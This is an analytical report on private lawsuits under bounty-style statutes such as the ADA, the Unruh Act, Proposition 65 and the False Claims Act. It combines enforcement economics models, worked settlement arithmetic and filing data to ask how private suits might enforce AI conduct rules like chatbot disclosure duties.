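# What serial private lawsuits under bounty-style statutes predict for the enforcement of AI conduct rules

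## How bounty-style enforcement works

In the United States, public agencies enforce some laws and leave others largely to private people, who earn money by suing. A shopper who uses a wheelchair can sue a store that has no ramp. A hospital clerk who spots false bills to Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. A statute that lets private people, and not only public agencies, sue over violations gives them what lawyers call a private right of action. A bounty-style statute also gives them a financial reason to sue, through lawyers' fees, a fixed sum per violation or a share of the penalty. Most of the suits come from a small number of serial plaintiffs, people or organizations that file many similar suits under the same statute, and from the law firms that represent them.

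Bounty-style statutes pay private people to enforce a rule. This report is about whether that improves behavior, and whether it would do so for AI systems. An AI conduct rule is a legal duty about what an AI system says or does to users, such as a duty to disclose that a chatbot is not human. In some states, private people can already enforce that disclosure duty in court. A chatbot may follow such a rule in one conversation and break it in the next, so compliance should be measured by its violation rate, the share of its conversations in which it breaks the rule.

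### One suit from start to finish

Kenneth Munson, who uses a wheelchair, visited a Del Taco restaurant in San Bernardino, California. He alleged that barriers in the parking area and restrooms denied him legally required access, and he sued for an injunction, damages and lawyers' fees. The Supreme Court of California recounted these facts in *Munson v. Del Taco* (2009). They are ordinary enough that the case is a fair guide to how such suits proceed.

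Someone first has to find the violation. Munson said he found it as a customer. Other plaintiffs are testers, who seek a service to find out whether the provider obeys the law. Courts have disagreed over when testers have standing, which requires that a plaintiff has suffered an injury of a kind the court recognizes.

In many fields, the plaintiff's lawyer next sends a demand letter that describes the violation and names a sum that would settle it. In 2012, California banned such demands for money before filing in disputes over physical access, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 649 (Lowenthal)* (2026), an analysis of a disability access bill. Other statutes require some kind of letter. Under a notice-and-cure rule, the plaintiff must warn the defendant and allow time to fix the violation before suing.

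Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the 1990 federal law that requires businesses open to the public to be accessible, has no notice-and-cure rule, and lawyers who sue under it often give no warning. In *The Perversity of Limited Civil Rights Remedies* (2006), Bagenstos attributed this to the remedies the statute allows. A private plaintiff can win lawyers' fees and an injunction, here a court order to remove the barrier, but no damages. In *Buckhannon* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs recover fees only when a court's action changes the legal relationship between the parties. If a store builds a ramp before judgment, the court has nothing left to order and the plaintiff's lawyer collects no fee. A warning letter gives the store more time to do this, so even a lawyer who wants only the ramp and an ordinary fee does best to sue first. Bagenstos based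 this argument on incentives, not data, but it is hard to see how a lawyer who lives on such fees could afford to give warning.

Munson's complaint joined the federal claim to a claim under California's Unruh Civil Rights Act, which provides statutory damages. Any violation of the ADA also violates the Unruh Act, and the defendant owes a fixed sum per violation without proof of how much the plaintiff lost. Section 52 of the Civil Code, in FindLaw's text, sets the award at up to three times the actual damage and never less than $4,000 per offense. If a jury awards less, the judge should raise the verdict to the minimum, according to Justia's *CACI No. 3067. Unruh Civil Rights Act*, the state's model jury instruction. Offenses are counted by denials of access, not by individual barriers, so a bad parking space and a bad restroom door on one visit would normally make one offense. The *Munson*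 court also held that a plaintiff who proves an ADA violation need not prove that the business meant to discriminate.

Both statutes provide for fee shifting, which makes a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's lawyers. The rule mostly favors plaintiffs. Under the ADA, a winning defendant recovers its own fees only if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable or groundless.

California classes anyone who has filed ten or more of these complaints in twelve months as a "high-frequency litigant." These plaintiffs must pay an extra $1,000 to file, and their complaints must explain what brought them to the area and why they wanted to enter that business. The defendant can then ask the court to pause the case and hold an early conference.

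If the restaurant repairs everything, the federal claim ends, but the damages for the past visit remain. Under the Civil Code section that FindLaw reproduces, the minimum drops to $1,000 per offense if the business fixes every barrier in the claim within 60 days of receiving the complaint and meets one further condition. A small business that has never had an access inspection can reduce the minimum to $2,000 by making repairs within 30 days. If the restaurant keeps fighting, it must pay its own lawyer by the hour and, if it loses, the other side's lawyer too. A modest amount of litigation can cost more than $4,000, so a settlement suits both sides. The restaurant pays some money and usually promises to make repairs. The plaintiff's lawyer must then tell a state commission how the claim ended and whether the barriers were removed.

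### Seven statutes compared

The main American regimes differ in who may sue, in what a winner collects and in how much warning the defendant gets.

| Statute | Who may sue | What they can win | Notice before suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA Title III, 42 U.S.C. § 12188 (access to businesses) | A person who faces disability discrimination, or is about to | Injunction and lawyers' fees; no damages | None |
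| Unruh Act, California Civil Code § 52 (discrimination by businesses) | A person whom a business denies equal access | Up to three times actual damages, at least $4,000 per offense; fees | None |
| Proposition 65, California Health and Safety Code § 25249.7 (toxic chemicals) | Anyone acting in the public interest | 25% of a penalty of up to $2,500 a day per violation; injunction; fees | More than 60 days, to the business and to public prosecutors |
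| False Claims Act, 31 U.S.C. §§ 3729–3730 (fraud on the federal government) | Anyone with evidence of the fraud, in the government's name | 15–25% of the recovery if the government takes over the case, 25–30% if not; fees | None to the defendant; the complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the government investigates |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act, 47 U.S.C. § 227(b)(3) (automated calls and texts) | A person or business that receives an unlawful call | Actual loss or $500 per violation, whichever is more; up to triple if willful; no fee shifting | None |
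| Biometric Information Privacy Act, 740 ILCS 14/20 (fingerprints and face scans in Illinois) | A person whose rights the company violated | Actual loss or, if more, $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one; fees | None |
| Private Attorneys General Act, California Labor Code § 2699 (workplace law) | An employee who suffered a violation, for the state and for co-workers | 35% of penalties, shared among the affected employees; the default penalty is $100 per employee per pay period; fees | Written notice to the state labor agency and the employer, then about 65 days' wait |

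The ADA's enforcement section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, gives private plaintiffs the remedies of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The borrowed provision, the U.S. Code's *Civil actions for injunctive relief*, covers only "preventive relief." Damages and civil penalties are available only when the Attorney General sues.

Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, has the most elaborate procedure. It requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to any of roughly 900 chemicals that the state lists as causes of cancer or reproductive harm. A private enforcer who finds a product without the required warning sends a notice to the business and to public prosecutors. The notice includes a certificate of merit, which is a signed statement that someone with relevant expertise has reviewed the evidence and that the case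 is sound. The Attorney General can respond with a letter saying the case has no merit. If no prosecutor takes up the case within the notice period, the enforcer may sue. The notice period mainly gives the state time to step in, because a business can end the matter by correcting the problem only for a few narrow kinds of exposure.

One complaint on file with the California Attorney General calculates a penalty of about $912,000 per violation, based on $2,500 a day for 365 days. Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017) shows a quarter of the penalty going to the person who sued, which would be about $228,000. But judges may award far less, since they must weigh the severity of the violation, the defendant's good faith and the economic effect of the penalty.

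Proposition 65 also requires a judge to approve the settlement of any private suit, after finding that the warning complies with the law and that the fees and penalty are reasonable. The legislature tightened this test in September 2026. Under the new text, in CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026), the judge must also find that the settlement is in the public interest and provides a public benefit, which the court presumes if the defendant reduces the exposure or gives a warning for the first time. Bills of this kind take effect on January 1, 2027, according to CalChamber's *Status Report* (2026). The Attorney General had asked for the change after intervening in several private settlements. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) describes one over Bumble Bee Foods products, which he argued allowed exposure to rise significantly without a warning. Evidently, both parties can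 accept a settlement that does not help the people the rule protects.

The False Claims Act has a different sort of enforcer, often an insider who knows something the government does not. The defendant owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The penalty rises with inflation. The Department of Justice's *Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustments for 2025* (2025) multiplied it by 1.02598, which brought it to between $14,308 and $28,619 per claim, according to Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025). ArentFox Schiff's *Baseline, Not a Finish Line* (2026) still gave the same range in the middle of this year. By contrast, the $500 for an unlawful call has not changed since Congress set it in 1991.

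Small fixed damages add up when a company commits many violations. At $500 per text, a company that sends 100,000 unlawful texts owes $50 million, and a class action lets one law firm collect for all the recipients together. Damages could grow even faster under the Illinois biometric statute, since an employee might scan a fingerprint several times a day. In 2024 the state's legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans of the same kind by the same company. California also rewrote its Private Attorneys General Act that year and raised the employees' share of penalties from 25% to 35%.

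### Why legislatures pay private enforcers

Public enforcement money is scarce, and the violations are numerous and individually small. The Justice Department can seek ADA penalties of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, before inflation adjustments, but it lacks the lawyers to do so often. Bagenstos cited a count of 107 settlements with public accommodations in ten years, less than one a month nationwide. He also cited a 2000 report by the National Council on Disability, which found that the department left a large proportion of complaints unopened.

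Victims will not fill the gap in enforcement unless they are paid, because the person who forces a shop to build a ramp bears the whole trouble of the suit, while every other wheelchair user in town shares the benefit. A legislature also cannot count on businesses to comply out of self-interest. Bagenstos argued that owners overestimate the cost of a ramp or underestimate the business it would bring, and the first accessible shop on an inaccessible street may gain few customers anyway. Such an owner responds to the compliance incentive, which is the difference between what a firm expects to pay in claims if it violates the rule and what it expects to pay if it complies.

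Private enforcers also keep working when a government loses interest. Polsky (2017), in *Proposition 65*, made this point to California legislators after years on the Attorney General's enforcement team, and credited the law with the reformulation of thousands of products. She gave examples, such as lead in tableware and in wine-bottle foil, but no count. Her admission of a weakness on her own side is more telling. She said enforcers cannot easily learn what is in a product, so they go after the few chemicals that are cheapest to test for. As a result, some product categories are sued heavily while others that are probably no cleaner escape.

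### The two standing complaints

Business groups say the system lets plaintiffs extort firms that obey the law. A plaintiff can threaten to sue over a false positive, a reported violation where the firm followed the rule, and the firm will pay if settling costs less than defending itself. This worry is serious, because a firm that expects to pay whether or not it complies has no incentive to comply.

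The available descriptions of these suits support a milder charge. In *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Judiciary criticized "unscrupulous actors" who use Proposition 65 to seek quick settlements with ample fees, but conceded that their suits relate to actual violations. Bagenstos also saw good reason to believe that most businesses facing serial ADA plaintiffs were breaking the law. The remaining complaint is that the suits are disproportionate, since the violation may be trivial, the owner may not have known of it, and much of the money goes to lawyers.

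Fear of lawsuits can also lead to defensive compliance, in which a firm takes steps to avoid being sued that do little for the rule's purpose. California's generic Proposition 65 warning is a textbook example. The state adopted it in 1988 as a safe harbor, a defined practice or threshold that protects whoever meets it from liability. The sign did not have to name a chemical or explain how to avoid it, and businesses posted it in parking garages and many other places. Polsky pointed out that industry itself had bargained for the vague wording. The state has since adopted more specific warnings.

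Disability advocates make the opposite complaint, that without these suits hardly anyone would enforce the law. In 2000 an accessibility consultant told Congress that probably fewer than one in ten buildings open to the public complied with the ADA. This was an informed guess rather than a survey result, but Bagenstos found a growing consensus among experts that this part of the law was underenforced. He also thought the two complaints reinforced each other. Legislators and judges who dislike serial suits cut back the remedies, which leaves only high-volume lawyers who sue without warning, and those lawyers' conduct then becomes the argument for further cuts.

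In 2026, California legislators considered AB 649, which would have given small businesses six years of protection from minimum damages if they paid for an access inspection, repaired everything it found and fixed any later complaint within 120 days. Disability groups that normally oppose notice-and-cure laws supported the bill because the protection depended on actual repairs. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing inspections that can cost more than $3,000 and a duty to produce building records within 72 hours for anyone who asked. The Assembly had passed the bill 78 to 0, but a Senate committee shelved it on August 13, according to LegiScan's *CA AB649*. A rival bill, SB 84, would have given businesses 120 days to make repairs after a warning letter, with no inspection required. It passed the Senate 34 to 2 in 2025 and then stalled in the Assembly's judiciary committee,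 according to LegiScan's *CA SB84*.

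## What economic models predict

California's arguments over damages and notice depend on how plaintiffs and businesses respond to financial incentives, which economists have modeled since the 1970s. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed handing much of law enforcement to private people and firms. Whoever first caught and convicted an offender would keep the entire fine, and an enforcer who lost would reimburse the defendant's legal expenses. The scheme was partly meant to prevent bribery. A salaried official gains less from a conviction than the offender loses, which leaves room for a bribe, but an enforcer who keeps the whole fine has no reason to accept less. Becker and Stigler thought competing enforcers could match the results of an ideal public agency. Bounty-style statutes offer a similar reward but mostly don't require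 plaintiffs who lose to reimburse defendants.

### Too much enforcement, or too little

Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, formally modeled private law enforcement and found a flaw in it. They assumed that many enforcers compete, that private enforcers and public agencies face the same costs, that every penalty is a fine and that courts make no mistakes. In their model, enforcers keep entering until the fine only just covers the average cost of catching an offender.

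Suppose a violation does $100 of harm. A public agency could catch every violator and fine each one $100. It could also catch one in ten and fine each $1,000, which deters about as well and costs far less. A sensible agency therefore sets a high fine and keeps the chance of detection low. But a private enforcer who can earn $1,000 per violator will spend up to $1,000 to catch one, so the chance of detection climbs well above one in ten. The legislature can lower the fine to discourage this, but even at the best fine, private enforcers do more than would minimize the combined cost of violations and enforcement. Landes and Posner called this the overenforcement theorem. They noted that it compares private enforcers with an ideal agency, and an understaffed real one may do worse than either.

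Excess enforcement is greatest where anyone may sue and the first to file takes the reward, roughly as under Proposition 65. If only victims may sue, as under the Illinois biometric statute, enforcers duplicate less of each other's work. A single enforcer that controlled every claim would enforce even less, because it would take into account that catching more violators leaves fewer to catch.

A legislature could also pay enforcers only part of what defendants owe. Landes and Posner warned that this would again give defendants and enforcers a reason to arrange bribes. Under Proposition 65, the enforcer keeps a quarter of the penalty. If the penalty is $100,000, the enforcer gets $25,000, so the enforcer and the defendant would both gain from a private payment of $50,000 that the state does not share. This is a good reason to require a judge to review the fees and the penalty in each settlement.

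Polinsky (1979), in *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. A public agency can run at a loss, but a private enforcer has to earn enough in fines to pay for the work. When a violation is very harmful, the goal is to deter almost everyone from committing it, which would leave a private enforcer with almost no fines to collect.

In his worked example, each person has $100, which caps the fine, and would gain between $0 and $100 from a violation, with every amount equally likely. Catching all violators would cost $25 per member of the population, and catching half would cost half as much. Competing enforcers break even when a quarter of the population violates the rule, because a $100 fine on one person in four brings in $25 per member of the population. If fewer people violate it, enforcers lose money and some quit. So a quarter of the population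 keeps violating the rule, however much harm that does.

Under Polinsky's formulas, a public agency with the same costs would choose the same level of deterrence as competing private enforcers if each violation did $100 of harm. When the harm is between $62.50 and $100, competing enforcers enforce too much. Above $100 they enforce too little, and at $125 the agency would deter everyone.

A single dominant enforcer deters much less than competing enforcers do, leaving more than 60% of the population in violation. Raising its reward above the fine barely helps. Even an unlimited bounty would leave half the population in violation, because an enforcer who deterred everyone would have no one left to catch. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* strengthens this point with a later model of an enforcer who earns a reward per detection. A few law firms that dominate a field might behave a little like this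 enforcer, although any firm that held back would risk losing cases to a rival. With competing enforcers, Polinsky found that a large enough bounty can eliminate the shortfall, but a reward larger than the fine also makes it profitable to invent violations.

The two theorems suggest that bounties draw too many suits over minor violations and too few where nearly everyone needs to comply. I expect the second problem to be harder to fix, since a legislature can always cut the reward to discourage excess suits. But neither model closely fits the real statutes. Legislatures set damages at round figures such as $4,000, which have no clear relation to anyone's wealth or to the harm done, and fee shifting reimburses much of the enforcer's cost.

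Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, gave a more general reason to expect the wrong number of suits. A plaintiff ignores the legal costs that a suit imposes on other people, which encourages too many suits, and ignores the suit's value in deterring others, which encourages too few. Suppose the two sides spend $50,000 on lawyers over a $4,000 claim. That spending is worthwhile if forty other restaurants hear about the case and each make $2,000 worth of useful improvements as a result, and mostly wasted if nobody else changes anything, but the plaintiff's decision to sue is the same in both cases.

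### What a case settles for

The models so far treat the legal penalty as the price of a violation. When a case settles, the defendant pays an amount that depends on what each side expects from a trial. Suppose damages are $4,000, each side would spend $25,000 to litigate to the end, and only a winning plaintiff recovers fees. For simplicity, the plaintiff and the plaintiff's lawyer count as one party, and both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 60%.

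At trial, the plaintiff has a 60% chance of gaining $4,000 and a 40% chance of losing $25,000 in unpaid legal work, for an expected loss of $7,600. The defendant spends $25,000 on its own lawyer either way and has a 60% chance of owing another $29,000 in damages and fees, so it expects to lose $42,400. Any payment below $42,400 leaves both sides better off than a trial. If they settle at the midpoint between the plaintiff's expected result of minus $7,600 and the defendant's expected loss of $42,400, the defendant pays $17,400, more than four times the $4,000 in damages.

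If *p* is the plaintiff's chance of winning, *D* the damages and *C* each side's costs, the plaintiff expects to gain *p*(*D* + *C*) − *C* and the defendant expects to lose *p*(*D* + *C*) + *C*. The midpoint between these amounts is *p*(*D* + *C*). The same method gives the midpoint under other fee rules.

| Who pays the lawyers | Plaintiff's chance | Plaintiff's expected result at trial | Defendant's expected loss at trial | Midpoint |
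|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing defendant pays both sides; losing plaintiff pays only its own | 60% | −$7,600 | $42,400 | $17,400 |
| Same | 20% | −$19,200 | $30,800 | $5,800 |
| Each side pays its own | 60% | −$22,600 | $27,400 | $2,400 |
| Same | 20% | −$24,200 | $25,800 | $800 |
| Loser pays both sides | 60% | −$17,600 | $32,400 | $7,400 |
| Same | 20% | −$39,200 | $10,800 | −$14,200 |

Under one-way fee shifting, a plaintiff who will probably lose can still hope for $5,800, more than the full statutory damages. Fees matter much more than damages here. If each side paid its own lawyer, the midpoint for the stronger claim would fall from $17,400 to $2,400. If losing plaintiffs also had to pay the winner's lawyers, similar to what Becker and Stigler proposed, the weaker claim would have a negative value and the plaintiff should drop it.

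### When the threat to sue is credible

The midpoint assumes that the plaintiff would go to trial. In the 60% case, the plaintiff expects to lose $7,600 at trial, and a defendant who knows this could refuse to pay and wait for the plaintiff to give up. With these figures, a trial is worthwhile for the plaintiff only if the chance of winning is above 86%. Economists call a suit below that threshold a negative-expected-value suit.

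Bebchuk (1996), in *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue*, pointed out that litigants pay for a case in stages. Suppose each side's $25,000 is split equally between two stages. A plaintiff who has paid for the first stage cannot get that $12,500 back by quitting. Continuing costs another $12,500 and brings in an expected $17,400 of damages and fees, so the plaintiff will continue. The defendant expects this and settles, again at a midpoint of $17,400. The plaintiff can therefore spend $12,500 on the first stage to reach a $17,400 settlement, so the threat to start the case is credible too, and the defendant does better to settle at once.

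The 20% claim fails this test with two stages, because a plaintiff would not spend $12,500 to collect an expected $5,800, but it passes with five stages of $5,000 each. In *On Divisibility and Credibility* (1996), Bebchuk showed that dividing the costs into more stages can help the plaintiff and never hurts.

Schwartz and Wickelgren (2007) objected in *Advantage Defendant* that this result depends heavily on how the parties bargain. If they trade offers back and forth, the plaintiff's option of continuing sets a minimum for the settlement but does not get the plaintiff half of what both sides save by settling. In the two-stage example, continuing is worth $4,900 to the plaintiff after the first stage, so the defendant would need to offer only that much. The threat fails from the start because no one would spend $12,500 to get $4,900.

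That objection is serious when a plaintiff sues only once, but a serial plaintiff has other ways to make the threat credible. *Negative Expected-Value Suits* (Bebchuk and Klement 2009) reviews several of them. A lawyer with a hundred similar cases can build a reputation for going to trial, and can afford to lose $7,600 on one trial if the other ninety-nine defendants hear about it. A client who owes the lawyer nothing unless the case succeeds also has little reason to drop it. And the defendant may have to spend money first, since a lawyer can copy an old complaint in minutes while the business that receives it has to hire someone to answer.

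Defendants are also often unsure whether a plaintiff would go to trial. Bebchuk's *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* showed that a defendant may therefore pay a plaintiff who never would. Demand letters make it harder to tell. *A Theory of Pre-Litigation Settlement* (2018) models a market where anyone may send a demand and the plaintiff knows more than the defendant. Its main example is patent claims by companies that make no products. Someone with a weak claim can send the same letter as someone with a strong one, and the recipient has to decide how much to pay to settle without finding out which kind of claim it is.

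### When suits reward compliance

A firm that expects to settle for $17,400 still has no reason to obey the law unless obeying makes a claim less likely. If the payment would be the same either way, the compliance incentive is

(chance of a claim if violating − chance of a claim if complying) × payment.

Suppose a violator has a 10% chance of facing a claim each year and a compliant firm has a 2% chance. The compliance incentive is the difference, 8%, multiplied by $17,400, or $1,392 a year. If careless plaintiffs or error-prone website scanners raise the compliant firm's chance to 8%, the incentive drops to $348, and at 10% it disappears.

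Settlement payments can rise as deterrence falls. In a hypothetical market, 1,000 firms would each have to spend $1,000 a year to comply, and each claim settles for $17,400. If the yearly chance of a claim is 10% for firms that violate the law and 2% for firms that comply, compliance saves each firm an average of $1,392 a year in settlements. All the firms therefore comply, and together they pay about $348,000 a year to settle mistaken claims. If the chance for compliant firms is instead 8%, compliance saves only $348, so no firm complies and together they pay $1.74 million. Plaintiffs' lawyers would collect five times as much even though the law no longer changed any firm's behavior. The number of suits or settlements is therefore a poor measure of deterrence.

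The formula understates the incentive to comply because it assumes that complying firms pay as much as violators. A plaintiff with a bad claim should have a lower chance of winning and so settle for less. If violators face a 10% chance of a claim and pay $17,400, while complying firms face an 8% chance and pay $5,800, the incentive is $1,740 minus $464, or $1,276. That is enough to make every firm in the example above comply. The incentive therefore depends a good deal on whether the two sides can tell a sound claim from a mistaken one before they settle. In Baker and Malani's account of accuracy in trials, it also grows with the gap between the penalties for guilt and innocence. *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1992) examines why it is worth spending money to reduce errors about who is liable.

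Landes and Posner were less worried about mistaken claims. They listed several ways an enforcer might increase its income, such as inventing a violation, prosecuting an innocent person or waiting for an attempted crime to succeed because the penalty would be larger. They thought framing innocent people would usually be unprofitable, because true claims are easier to prove. This reasoning is reasonable for trials, but an enforcer can reach an early settlement without proving its claim.

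The formula also explains defensive compliance. A firm gains from anything that makes a claim less likely, whether or not it helps the people the law is meant to protect. If a $50 blanket warning and a $1,000 repair would each lower the chance of a claim from 10% to 2%, each would save the firm $1,392, so the firm will choose the cheaper warning.

### Bagenstos's vicious cycle

Bagenstos argued that the ADA's limited remedies lead to the serial suits that critics cite as grounds for limiting remedies further. Part of his argument is that judges calculate fees by multiplying the hours a lawyer reasonably spent by the market rate, and the Supreme Court does not let them add anything for the risk of losing. A lawyer with paying clients earns that rate on every case, while a disability lawyer earns it only on successful cases. Lawyers who stay in the field tend to be committed to the cause, unusually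 good at picking winners or able to handle cases cheaply. Bringing similar cases repeatedly helps them pick winners and keep costs down, because the access rules are long and depend heavily on context, and a lawyer who already knows them needs little study for each new case.

In the settlement model, when damages are zero, as under the ADA, the plaintiff's side expects *pC* − *C* from a trial, where *p* is the chance of winning and *C* is the legal cost, which is recovered only after a win. This can never be more than zero. Even with a 95% chance of winning, a lawyer whose work costs $25,000 would lose an average of $1,250 a case. A specialist who spends only $15,000 to do work that a court values at $25,000 breaks even with a 60% chance of winning.

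The model also supports his view on notice. For a fees-only claim with a 60% chance of success, the midpoint of the settlement range would be $15,000, but a store that can end the case by building a $2,000 ramp has little reason to pay that. If the store finishes the ramp before the lawyer files, the plaintiff has no standing to seek an injunction.

Bagenstos's explanation of why lawyers sue in bulk is less convincing. If limited remedies were the main cause, more generous remedies should make serial suits less common. In the model, damages make every claim more valuable without reducing the advantages of repetition, so a specialist should file more cases. California fits the model better. State law there adds damages, yet one of the cases Bagenstos cited involved a plaintiff who had filed more than 400 federal disability suits. Specialization probably explains the volume of suits, and the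 limits on remedies explain why lawyers file them without warning.

The model does not cover the political half of the cycle. As evidence for that half, Bagenstos pointed to a bill requiring advance notice, which members introduced in four consecutive Congresses, and to judges who dismissed suits or denied fees because of how many cases a plaintiff had brought. This evidence shows a lasting wish to restrict the suits, but not that earlier restrictions created that wish.

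His warning that weaker remedies would reduce compliance was better supported. He cited a 1993 formal model by Keith Hylton in which fee rules that favor plaintiffs increase both compliance and settlement. In the calculations here, with claim chances of 10% and 2%, taking away the plaintiff's right to fees also reduces the compliance incentive, from $1,392 to $192.

### Agencies as gatekeepers

Stephenson (2005), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, argued that Congress should often let the agency in charge of a law decide whether private parties may sue under it, and on what terms. Whether private suits help depends on the details of each field, and an agency knows those details better than Congress does and can change its policy more easily.

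His most useful point is about rules that legislatures deliberately write broadly. They often do this because it is hard to describe every harmful act in advance, and they trust public prosecutors to leave harmless violations alone. A private plaintiff who earns money from each violation has no reason to do the same. The government must then accept suits over trivial breaches, narrow the rule and let some harmful conduct through, or spend heavily on writing a more exact one. This problem differs from false positives because the defendants have broken the rule.

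Private suits can also make firms less willing to cooperate with regulators. Stephenson cited nursing homes that had helped write rules for their industry. Private plaintiffs then based fraud claims on violations of those rules. A firm that expects this has good reason to keep its standards vague. Stephenson also acknowledged that private plaintiffs sometimes invent methods that agencies later adopt, such as using testers in housing cases.

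He also wanted courts to read unclear statutes as giving agencies this power, relying on the *Chevron* doctrine of deference to agencies. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, but Congress could still delegate the power explicitly.

*Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers* distinguishes two ways an agency can act as gatekeeper. It can decide wholesale whether a kind of suit should exist, or it can work case by case, blocking bad suits and helping good ones. When the California Attorney General states in a letter that a Proposition 65 claim has no merit, that is a mild version of the case-by-case approach. Case-by-case screening strengthens the incentive to comply if it removes mistaken claims and leaves sound ones alone. Screening that lowered a complying firm's chance of a claim from 8% to 2% would raise the incentive from $348 back to $1,392.

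An agency would need staff and expertise to screen private claims well. *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers* gives reasons to doubt that agencies are able or willing to do it, but notes that they should be judged against the other institutions that might. Screening a claim should take less work than investigating and litigating it. But an agency that cannot investigate many of the complaints it already receives may not have time to read thousands of private claims.

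## Court and settlement records on who sues and how cases end

Court records can supply some of the inputs to these models, such as how many claims plaintiffs bring, which lawyers bring them and how soon the cases end. They are less useful for measuring the most important input, the difference between a violator's chance of facing a claim and a complying firm's, because few cases reach a ruling on whether the defendant broke the law. Many of the people who count the cases also have a stake in the results.

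### How many suits there are

Seyfarth Shaw, a law firm that defends businesses, counts federal suits filed under Title III of the ADA. Its lawyers Vu, Launey and Ryan (2026) counted 5,006 in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of 4,463 in the first halves of the previous four years. The yearly total peaked at 11,452 in 2021. In 2025 it was 8,667 (Launey and Vu, 2026). The overall figures come from PACER, the federal courts' docket system, which puts Title III suits in the same category as disability suits against state and local governments, so the firm's researchers read the complaints and remove the government cases.

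Federal suits over websites that people with disabilities cannot use rose from 2,452 in 2024 to 3,117 in 2025, more than a third of the federal total. Launey and Vu found these by searching a court news service for keywords and checking the results by hand, so they may have missed some. UsableNet, a company that sells accessibility services, counted 3,195 federal suits in its *2025 Year-End Digital Accessibility Lawsuit Report*. The two counts differ by less than 3%, so the federal figure is probably about right. But UsableNet also found 1,919 suits in the state courts of New York and California, so a count of federal suits alone leaves out more than a third of the suits it found.

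In *Preserving Protections, Curbing ADA Litigation Abuse*, Perry and Liegel (2023) used Lex Machina, a commercial litigation database, to count 12,298 suits in 2021, about 850 more than Seyfarth. Seyfarth's removal of government cases may explain some of the gap. They did the count for the Institute for Legal Reform, which campaigns for limits on lawsuits and is part of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. They described the rise from 3,535 suits in 2013 as a 349% increase, but the correct figure is 248%, since the 2021 count is about three and a half times the 2013 count.

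These totals can change sharply without any change in how accessible businesses are. California's federal courts received 360 website suits in 2021 and four in 2025, probably because appeals courts there held that the ADA does not cover businesses that exist only online. Elsewhere, a single law firm can greatly change a state's total. Equal Access Law Group has filed more than 1,000 website suits in federal courts since August 2024, according to *Website Accessibility Lawsuits* (2026), an alert from the law firm Barclay Damon. Of the Title III suits that Vu and colleagues counted in the first half of 2026, Equal Access Law Group filed 336 of the 505 in Illinois, and a different firm filed 121 of the 124 in Minnesota.

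### A few firms file most of them

Perry and Liegel counted 103,172 federal ADA cases filed between January 2009 and April 2023. Plaintiffs who filed at least eight cases in a year brought more than 80% of these cases. Eighteen law firms each filed more than 1,000 cases, for a combined 44,976, or 44% of the total. Potter Handy in California filed the most, with 13,340. Another 136 firms filed between 100 and 999 cases each and together accounted for 42%. The Institute for Legal Reform's summary of the study, *New ILR Research Shows Abusive ADA Lawsuits Skyrocketed*, gives 2021 as the end of the period for the 18 firms, but the full study consistently uses 2023.

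High-volume plaintiffs also accounted for about 98% of the growth in filings. Their filings rose from 2,367 in 2013 to 10,956 in 2021, while everyone else's rose only from 1,168 to 1,342. The Chamber wants fewer such suits and so has reason to stress this, but California's official figures show even greater concentration. Lawyers there must send their disability access complaints and demand letters to a state commission. In the California Commission on Disability Access' *Annual Report to the State Legislature* (2025), one firm, Manning Law, accounts for 42.2% of the year's 4,355 submissions, and the ten busiest firms account for 95.7%.

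Proposition 65 enforcement is similar. In 2024, about 40 private enforcers sent 5,398 notices of violation, an average of about 135 each. That total was the highest for any year since the law began, according to Roybal, McPherson and colleagues in *Prop 65 Year-End Highlights*. They work for Sheppard Mullin, a firm that advises companies facing these claims, but their figures come from the Attorney General's public database.

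Concentration fits Bagenstos's point that repetition keeps a lawyer's costs down. It affects which violations get attention, but it does not show that the claims are false. In California, at least 48% of the physical barriers lawyers reported in 2025 were in parking areas, outdoor routes or entrances. Critics say some lawyers look for violations from their cars, and a faulty parking space is easy to spot that way. It is also the first barrier a wheelchair user would meet, so the figures are consistent with honest plaintiffs too.

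The pattern is clearer for toxic chemicals. California has listed aflatoxins, which are poisons from molds that grow on food, as carcinogens since the 1980s. *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026), by Greenberg Traurig, another defense firm, reports that no one sent a notice about them until August 2025 and that enforcers sent about 60 in 2026. *CA Proposition 65* (2026), by Bureau Veritas, which sells product testing, reports that 60% of settlements and judgments in the second quarter of 2026 involved metals, mostly lead. This supports Polsky's complaint that enforcers concentrate on a few chemicals that are cheap to find. A company's risk of a claim seems to depend partly on whether an enforcer has already learned to bring that kind of case.

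### McBain's reply to the profit argument

Business groups call serial ADA litigation a cottage industry that turns copied complaints into quick settlements. In *High-Frequency Litigation*, McBain (2025) tested this claim on cases from 2019. She chose the three federal districts with the most ADA filings, which cover the Los Angeles area, South Florida and part of New York City. She identified the three most frequent plaintiffs in each district and read five complaints per plaintiff, along with the dockets, for a sample of 45 cases. Each of the nine plaintiffs had filed at least 70 suits that year, and the three in Florida together accounted for more than 46% of their district's access suits.

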